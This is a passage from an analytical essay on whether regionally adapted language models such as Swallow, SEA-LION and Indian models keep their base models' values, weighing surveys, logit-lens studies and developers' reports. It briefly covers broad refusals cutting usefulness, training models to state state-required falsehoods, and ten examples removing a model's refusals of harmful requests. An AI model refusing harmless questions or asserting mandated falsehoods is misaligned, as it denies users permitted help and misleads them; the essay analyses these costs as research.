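Broad refusals are the clearest case of a value change making a model less useful, because a model that refuses harmless questions is less useful even if its skills are intact. If it would answer 90% of a set of questions correctly but refuses a tenth of them at random, its score falls to 81%. The loss grows with the breadth of the rule. A ban on explaining how to make a nerve agent has almost no effect, but a ban on anything that mentions toxic chemicals would make a model much worse at chemistry. If the refusals also train a reasoning model to skip its reasoning, its performance falls on subjects unrelated to the rule too.

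Training a model to state required falsehoods should reduce its capability for a different reason, which is that facts depend on one another. A model that must deny a massacre also has to answer questions about its date, its victims, the trials that followed and the books about it. If training changes only the direct answer, the model will contradict itself, but changing the related facts too makes it less accurate about a whole period.

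DeepSeek-R1 offers some indirect evidence of how much capability a model loses when its values are changed. It often avoided political topics or gave the official line, yet removing that behaviour didn't noticeably raise its scores on general tests. Restrictions on a few hundred topics therefore seem to do little harm to mathematics or general knowledge. But those tests contain few questions about the censored events, so they would not show a loss of accuracy in Chinese history. If a state required false answers about biology or economics, the loss would probably be larger.

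### Language and values in one experiment

To compare the costs properly, a laboratory would make four versions of one base model: the original, one with new language training, one with new values, and one with both. Let $J_0$, $J_L$, $J_V$ and $J_{LV}$ be their English scores. The extra effect of combining the two changes is

$$I = J_{LV} - J_L - J_V + J_0.$$

Suppose the original scores 60, the language version 55 and the value version 59. If the combined version scores 54, the two losses add up and $I$ is zero. If it scores 48, the two kinds of training interfere with each other, and a laboratory that had already accepted the loss from language training would have a reason to avoid changing values.

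Thomson comes closest to this design, because its developers measured the capability loss from the new stances before running CPT. But that CPT taught professional knowledge, not a language. The models in the table below come from different families, so their losses can't be combined into a value for $I$.

| | No deliberate change of values | Deliberate change of values |
|---|---|---|
| No new language | DeepSeek-R1 as released, the starting point for the models on the right | R1 1776 and Huawei's DeepSeek-R1-Safe, both within about 1 point or 1% of R1 on the reported tests (developers' figures) |
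| New language | The first 7B Swallow model, which lost 5.0 points in English | SeaLLMs 3 in part, with very light language training and some safety examples for particular countries; no clear example with heavy language training and a deep change of values |

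## Does the cost keep value changes shallow?

Premise 4 is that developers limit value changes because they fear losing capability, and premise 5 is that the base model's defaults therefore survive. "Shallow" here can mean a small amount of training or a small change in the model's answers, and the two don't always go together. Zheng and colleagues needed only ten examples to stop a chat model from refusing harmful requests, while training on a hundred billion tokens of Japanese web text could leave a model's answers about marriage largely unchanged.

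### Small training sets and large changes

Jinnai (2024), in *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?*, measured how far a light intervention can shift a Japanese model's moral judgments. The experiment used three chat-tuned models, the first 7B Swallow and two that Japanese groups had trained from scratch, CALM2 and llm-jp. Each model read short sentences about everyday conduct and judged whether the behaviour was wrong. The correct answers were labels given by people in Japan for the JCommonsenseMorality dataset.

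Jinnai trained the models on 14,000 such sentences, using direct preference optimization (DPO) and LoRA. For comparison, he trained other copies on 14,000 sentences from ETHICS, a similar dataset with labels from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. He also machine-translated each dataset into the other language, to separate the effect of culture from that of language. The table shows the percentage of Japanese test sentences that each model judged correctly.

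| Training examples | CALM2 7B | llm-jp 13B | Swallow 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (three examples in the prompt) | 55.6 | 42.9 | 56.8 |
| Japanese judgments, in Japanese | 78.4 | 75.8 | 78.1 |
| Japanese judgments, in English | 67.7 | 70.3 | 76.3 |
| English speakers' judgments, in Japanese | 49.1 | 63.2 | 75.5 |
| English speakers' judgments, in English | 53.4 | 67.0 | 70.8 |

Swallow gained 21 points from Japanese judgments but almost 19 from English speakers' judgments translated into Japanese, so most of its improvement probably came from learning how to do the task. CALM2 gives better evidence of a change in values, because Japanese judgments raised its score by 23 points while the translated ones lowered it by 6.

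Japanese labellers considered the test sentence "I'm addicted to gambling" wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo's response identified no moral error in it. After CALM2 was trained on Japanese judgments, its response described gambling as morally wrong and listed the harm it does. So the effect of light tuning isn't necessarily small, at least on questions like those in the training data.

*Aligned but Flattened* (2026) fine-tuned models on answers to the World Values Survey and found that they matched the surveyed populations better on average but showed less diversity. A country that tuned a model this way might get one that presents the average national opinion as everyone's.

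### Indian models and their bases

The best evidence on premise 5 comes from India. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) gave the same surveys to six models adapted or built for India and six global models, including several that Indian models were adapted from.

Their first test used ten questions from the World Values Survey, such as how important God is in one's life. Each model answered every question 100 times, under ten differently worded instructions. The team then placed the models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which locates countries by how traditional or secular their people are and by how much they value self-expression over economic and physical security. With plain English questions, the average American was closer to India on this map than any of the Indian models. Sarvam-M was the closest Indian model, but its base, Mistral 3.1, was closer to India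 than it was.

The second test used 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. For each one, the team compared the model's spread of answers with those of the two populations:

$$\text{tilt} = \frac{\text{Sim}(\text{model},\text{India})-\text{Sim}(\text{model},\text{US})}{1-\text{Sim}(\text{India},\text{US})}.$$

Sim is 1 when two sets of answers match exactly. Suppose India and the United States have a similarity of 0.50 on some question, and the model's similarity is 0.50 with India and 0.61 with the United States. The tilt is then −0.11/0.50 = −0.22, so the model leans towards American opinion by 22% of the largest possible amount.

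That was Sarvam-M's average, and Mistral 3.1 leaned less. No model leaned towards India by a statistically significant amount. Three of the Indian models were close to neutral, but this might only mean that they answered poorly. The team averaged the results over every possible order of the options, so a model that always chose the first option would appear to favour all options equally.

The table gives two of the questions, with the shares of people and models choosing the most extreme answers.

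| Answer | India | US | Llama 3.1 8B | Sarvam-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military rule would be very bad | 17% | 63% | 99% | 98% |
| Military rule would be very good | 30% | 4% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Iran's government is a great danger | 13% | 51% | 97% | 48% |
| Iran's government is no danger | 23% | 3% | under 1% | under 1% |

Sarvam-M's answer on military rule doesn't reflect Indian opinion, but it also doesn't show that a default survived from its base model, Mistral, because Meta's Llama gave almost the same answer. Many developers train on similar English text and tune their models in similar ways, so unrelated models can share a stance. The tilt has a related weakness as evidence for premise 5, because it measures how close a model's answers are to those of two populations, and two models could have the same tilt while disagreeing on every question. To show inheritance, Sarvam-M's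 answers would have to match Mistral's more closely than Llama's.

The results show that regional training failed to bring Indian values into the models. It didn't reliably add cultural knowledge either. On 46 questions about Indian customs, Gajendra scored 45% and Airavata 52%, against 57% for their base, Llama 2. Sarvam-M scored 79% against Mistral's 81%. Only Aryabhatta improved, scoring 53% against 50% for Google's Gemma. Agarwal and colleagues report all four differences as statistically significant, but they asked each question 120 times, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. Sarvam-M's 2-point loss, for example, is equivalent to about one question out of the 46.

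The team also tested the models in ordinary use by asking 115 Indians to write short pieces, including essays about a favourite festival and a favourite food. Some wrote unaided, and the others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed. Suggestions from both models pushed the writing towards Western or exoticized descriptions of India.

### How much the questions matter

Telling the global models to answer as an average person in India moved them about 20% closer to India on the map, but moved the Indian models only 6% closer. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that regional training made the Indian models more rigid. A simpler explanation is that some of them follow instructions badly, and the team had to give such models extra guidance on how to format their answers.

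Translating the questions into Hindi moved the Indian models 18% closer to India, but mainly because they moved closer to the United States, which lies in the same direction. On the opinion questions, changing the prompt or language never shifted the average tilt by more than 0.06.

A deeper problem with questionnaires is that people and models may act differently from how they answer. Farid and colleagues put their own questionnaire results in an appendix because earlier work had found models' direct answers to psychological questionnaires unreliable. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected surveys and judgments about concrete situations from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. People's answers to abstract questions only weakly predicted which values they put first in a particular situation, and the order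 could reverse from one topic to another. A model could therefore match a country's survey answers and still give its people advice they find strange.

Matched comparisons like the Indian one are rare, and no published study seems to have given a value survey to both a Japanese or Southeast Asian model and its base. The closest Southeast Asian evidence is the cultural part of SEA-HELM, on which AI Singapore compared SEA-LION v4.8 with the original NVIDIA models. The 120B model improved in all seven languages, including from 48.8 to 67.9 in Indonesian and from 50.2 to 62.0 in Thai. The 30B model improved in Filipino, Malay, Indonesian and Vietnamese but fell from 50.7 to 49.0 in Thai, where NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning scored 65.6.

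These scores mostly measure whether a model understands how cultural items relate to one another, so they can rise without any change in its values. Some of the gain may also come from better instruction-following, which a model needs for a test on any subject. In Burmese, for example, the 120B model's cultural score rose from 0 to 37.7, while its instruction-following score rose from 18.0 to 61.7.

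### The language of Swallow's middle layers

For Japanese, *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Kyoto University, compared the internal workings of the 13B versions of Llama 2, Swallow and LLM-jp. LLM-jp is a useful comparison because its developers trained it from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

Each of these models processes text in 40 layers, and only the last one normally produces a word. The team used a method called the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an earlier layer:

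$$p^{(i)} = \text{softmax}\!\left(U h^{(i)}\right).$$

Here $h^{(i)}$ is the model's internal state at layer $i$, and the matrix $U$ turns a state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores roughly indicate which word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. The researchers tracked 166 words in four languages as the models translated them, repeated them or supplied them from a definition.

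When the required answer was Japanese, Llama 2's middle layers gave more probability to the English word, and Japanese became more probable only near the final layers. Swallow's middle layers gave probability to both languages. LLM-jp used almost no English when the task was entirely in Japanese. When the task involved neither language, as in French or Chinese, Swallow still used both internally, usually English more than Japanese. Continued pretraining (CPT) on 100 billion tokens had changed Swallow's internal processing a great deal, but the model still used English internally.

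The team then asked in which month the Japanese school year begins. The answer is April, but Llama 2's middle layers favored September, when American schools start. In Swallow, the American answer appeared in only one layer, and in LLM-jp it didn't appear at all. The group's slides, *What Language Do Japanese-specialized Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues), extend this to 49 questions whose answers differ between the two countries, asked in Japanese about "this country" without naming it. On average, Llama 2 reached the American answer first, Swallow produced a mixture, and LLM-jp was unaffected by the American answers.

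This is the clearest sign that Swallow retains something American, although it concerns facts such as school terms and the highest mountain. Nobody has used the method to compare opinions about family or religion. Another experiment by the team suggests how an opinion could survive a change of language. The researchers took 30 pairs of English and Japanese words and calculated the average difference between Swallow's state at layer 26, where the English word usually ranked above the Japanese one, and its state at the last layer. Adding that difference to the state at layer 26 turned the English word into its Japanese equivalent. If whole opinions work like single words, which is far from certain, a model could keep an opinion and merely express it in Japanese.

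*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found a similar pattern in reasoning models by applying the logit lens to the first word of the thinking trace. Alibaba's Qwen3 switched to English in earlier layers than a Swallow model did, but Swallow also ended in English. The paper calls this evidence suggestive, not causal, and its analysis can't distinguish Japanese tokens from Chinese ones because the languages share so many characters.

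### What developers say they were protecting

Premise 4 is about the developers' motives, so their accounts matter. The developers explain in detail how they protected the base model's skills (see the table), but none mentions limiting value training for that purpose.

| Project | Skills the developers wanted to keep | How they protected them | Training aimed at values |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeaLLMs 3 (2024) | English and Chinese | Trained about 0.1% of the weights | Safety examples for particular countries |
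| SEA-LION v3 (2025) | General skills, helpful answers | English and code in CPT, then merging | Preference training on regional data |
| Llama 3.3 Swallow (2025) | Coding | Rewritten code, a million coding examples | None described |
| GPT-OSS Swallow (2026) | Reasoning in English, mathematics, science and coding | Worked reasoning in CPT | None described |
| SEA-LION v4.8 (2026) | Reasoning and coding | Reasoning and code in CPT | None described |

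An omission from a technical report isn't strong evidence, because developers seldom write about things they chose not to try. But these teams are fairly open about trade-offs. Ng and colleagues say they accepted a slightly lower regional average for SEA-LION v3 in exchange for better conversation in Vietnamese and Thai. The Swallow LLM team reported a 14-point loss in coding and described a failed attempt to prevent it. If either team had dropped a stronger attempt to change the model's values because it hurt English performance, they would probably have mentioned it.

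SEA-LION v3's final merge still comes closest to supporting premise 4, although the scores it recovered were regional, not English.

Some developers made choices that suggest they didn't fear large changes to a finished model, although those choices were about capability. For v4.8, AI Singapore left out the usual final reduction in the learning rate so that the model would be easier to change in later tuning. In reinforcement learning for GPT-OSS Swallow, Swallow LLM removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

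### Foreign models as teachers

The Swallow LLM team trained Llama 3.3 Swallow on other models' answers, a decision that probably affects the model's values. The team says it would ideally have collected real users' requests and had people write suitable answers, but that this would have taken enormous time and effort. It chose to imitate other models because that was quick and cheap.

The team translated requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with chat models, into Japanese and had Google's Gemma 2 27B answer them. For the first answer in each conversation, Gemma wrote six candidates, scored them and kept the best. It also wrote follow-up exchanges, and the team discarded any that Gemma scored below 9 out of 10. Other data consisted of translated output from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Gemma's preferences therefore influenced the training both when it wrote answers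 and when it selected them.

The finished model scored 0.772 for Japanese conversation and Gemma scored 0.768, which the team takes as a sign that Swallow inherited Gemma's conversational ability. It may have inherited some of Gemma's opinions too, given what *Value Drifts* found about supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* cites work that likewise treats tuning, not just pretraining data, as decisive for the worldview a model expresses.

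By 2026 the teacher was OpenAI's gpt-oss, which wrote answers and thinking traces for the same kind of requests. The team used these in both CPT and SFT. OpenAI also had some indirect influence on the Japanese web text, which the team filtered with a small classifier it had trained to imitate gpt-oss-safeguard, a related OpenAI model.

SEA-LION has also had a variety of teacher models. Version 3's training data included 5 million examples generated by Gemma 2 27B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, as well as some material collected from native Southeast Asians. Like Typhoon-S, version 4.8 learned by distillation, and its teacher was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion weights. Its training applied the KL penalty used in preference training, but based it on distance from the teacher instead of the starting model.

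Suppose a question about marriage has a one-word answer, "yes" or "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 10%, the penalty is 0.75. It falls to 0.15 if the model lowers "yes" to 30%, and to zero at 10%. The penalty is calculated the same way whether the teacher's answer is better or just reflects a different opinion, so the model learns the teacher's opinions along with its better answers.

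For premise 5, it matters whether the teacher and the base model come from the same company. Llama 3.3 Swallow is built on Meta's Llama but learned much of its conversation from Google's Gemma, so any foreign values it has may come from Gemma rather than Llama. GPT-OSS Swallow and SEA-LION v4.8 each had a teacher from the same company as the base model, so the training probably reinforced the original defaults.

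### Data, demand and money

Lack of suitable data is a plausible reason for developers to leave values alone, though less so in Japan than elsewhere. JCommonsenseMorality, a Japanese ethics dataset, dates from 2023, and *JETHICS* (2025) added another. But both were built to test moral judgment, and a chat model trained on them would mainly learn to label conduct as right or wrong. *JETHICS* also warns that only three or four people labelled each example and that the labels may contain biases, such as gender bias.

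Yao and colleagues argue that ordinary preference data has a different flaw. When people choose the better of two answers, they may be responding to its accuracy or fluency rather than its values. For their own dataset, the researchers asked participants directly which values should take priority in more than 6,000 situations, but it appeared only in October 2026, too late for any of the national models discussed here to use. Such data is presumably even scarcer for Burmese, Khmer or Lao.

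Jinnai says developers with little local data commonly use English preferences instead, and he tested this practice on CALM2. He translated real users' requests into Japanese, had CALM2 write two answers to each, and used a scoring model to choose between them. Only about 0.4% of the scoring model's training data was Japanese. This process raised CALM2's conversation score from 6.1 to 6.7 out of 10. Its score on the Japanese moral sentences rose from 55.6% to 72.1%, still 6 points below the version trained on Japanese judgments. Asked about the gambling addiction, it replied that it couldn't tell whether there was anything morally wrong. A team that used such data would get a better chat model and might never notice that it lacked local values.

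A developer would be especially unlikely to notice whether its model's values had changed if nobody asked it to check. Swallow LLM reports running more than 600 evaluation experiments in the 2024 fiscal year, so the team clearly had the capacity to test values, but its leaderboard has no such test. The team also made a considerable effort to meet a need its users had when it rebuilt the training data for GPT-OSS Swallow so that it could release the model under a more permissive licence.

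The Chinese government requires Chinese models to embody socialist values, according to *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Huawei and China Unicom both trained DeepSeek-R1 to meet Chinese rules, and China Unicom accepted slightly lower coding scores. A small capability loss evidently didn't stop a developer that had a strong reason to change the model's values.

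Money matters too, but more for paying people than for computing. AI Singapore used about 3,700 GPU-hours for CPT on the smaller v4.8 model. The later tuning took 12 hours and began with 72 GPUs, or roughly 860 GPU-hours. Training on 14,000 short sentences with LoRA would add very little. Recruiting hundreds of people and paying them to judge thousands of situations would cost far more. The Swallow team says it wanted to avoid this kind of expense.

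These explanations are connected, because a developer has little reason to pay for local data if there is no demand for different values, and a foreign teacher model is the obvious substitute for that data. The developers' statements support the role of time and cost. The role of demand is an inference from what they chose to test and from the Chinese exception.

### Did value changes deepen as forgetting fell?

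If developers limited value changes because they feared models would forget existing skills, they should have changed values more as that risk fell. Swallow's English losses had already shrunk sharply by 2024, and in 2026 GPT-OSS Swallow 20B improved on some English tests and got slightly worse on others.

Training aimed at values didn't grow over the same period. Jinnai lists the first Swallow chat model as tuned on English instructions. Later versions were trained to imitate foreign models, and Swallow LLM describes no training stage for Japanese values, even for the 2026 models. For SEA-LION, this kind of training may even have shrunk. Version 3 had preference training on regional data, but AI Singapore left safety to the users of v4.5 and describes no separate preference stage for v4.8.

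The risk of capability loss may have changed form rather than receded. Reasoning models can stop reasoning after quite light tuning, as the experiments with direct refusals showed, so developers in 2026 had a new reason for caution. Capability loss could therefore still explain why value changes stayed shallow. But the Swallow team responded to this problem by adding worked reasoning to its training examples, and it could have done the same with examples about values.

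Training recipes show only what developers tried to do, and nobody seems to have asked successive Swallow or SEA-LION models the same questions about values. Their answers may have become more Japanese or Southeast Asian as a side effect of better local text. Such an unplanned change in values would count against premise 5 but wouldn't support premise 4.

### Are models trained from scratch more local?

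If developers keep value changes shallow to avoid losing capabilities, we should also expect models trained from scratch to have more local values, because their developers have no inherited English or coding skills to lose. This is a weaker test because such models also have no inherited default values, so they could turn out more local whether or not their developers worried about losing capabilities.

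The Kyoto study fits the prediction, since LLM-jp was the only one of its three models that American answers didn't affect, but Jinnai's results don't fit it. Before training on the moral sentences, Swallow scored slightly higher than CALM2 and well above LLM-jp. After training on Japanese judgments, all three scored between 75.8% and 78.4%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an American model with none of this training, scored 75.7%.

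The largest comparison goes against the prediction. Haslett and colleagues gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires, 20 times each, and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. The Chinese group included Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3, which their developers pretrained themselves. One questionnaire used 19 questions from the World Values Survey on whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. The team measured similarity on a scale from −1 to 1, after adjusting for the tendency of some people and models to rate everything highly.

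On these 19 questions, the models' similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than to Chinese people, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking in the comparison group's language raised similarity to that group by 0.04, and telling the model it shared the group's nationality raised it by about the same amount. The other questionnaire, on moral foundations such as loyalty and purity, showed no significant difference between Chinese and American models. It also separates the two populations poorly, because the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people.

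The models had to reply with a single number. Five consistently refused some of the survey questions, so the team excluded them from the main survey comparison. An earlier study that Haslett and colleagues cite did find collectivist values in two Chinese models and individualist values in two American models, but its human sample was 30 Chinese students.

Chinese developers had the money to train from scratch and a government that demanded particular values, yet their models' answers on divorce and euthanasia looked more American than Chinese. One possible reason is that the government's demands, and the training that follows from them, concentrate on politics. Another is that these developers also train on large amounts of English text and on other models' answers. A model can therefore give American-looking answers without having an American base, so such answers from a localized model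 are weak evidence that it kept its base model's defaults.
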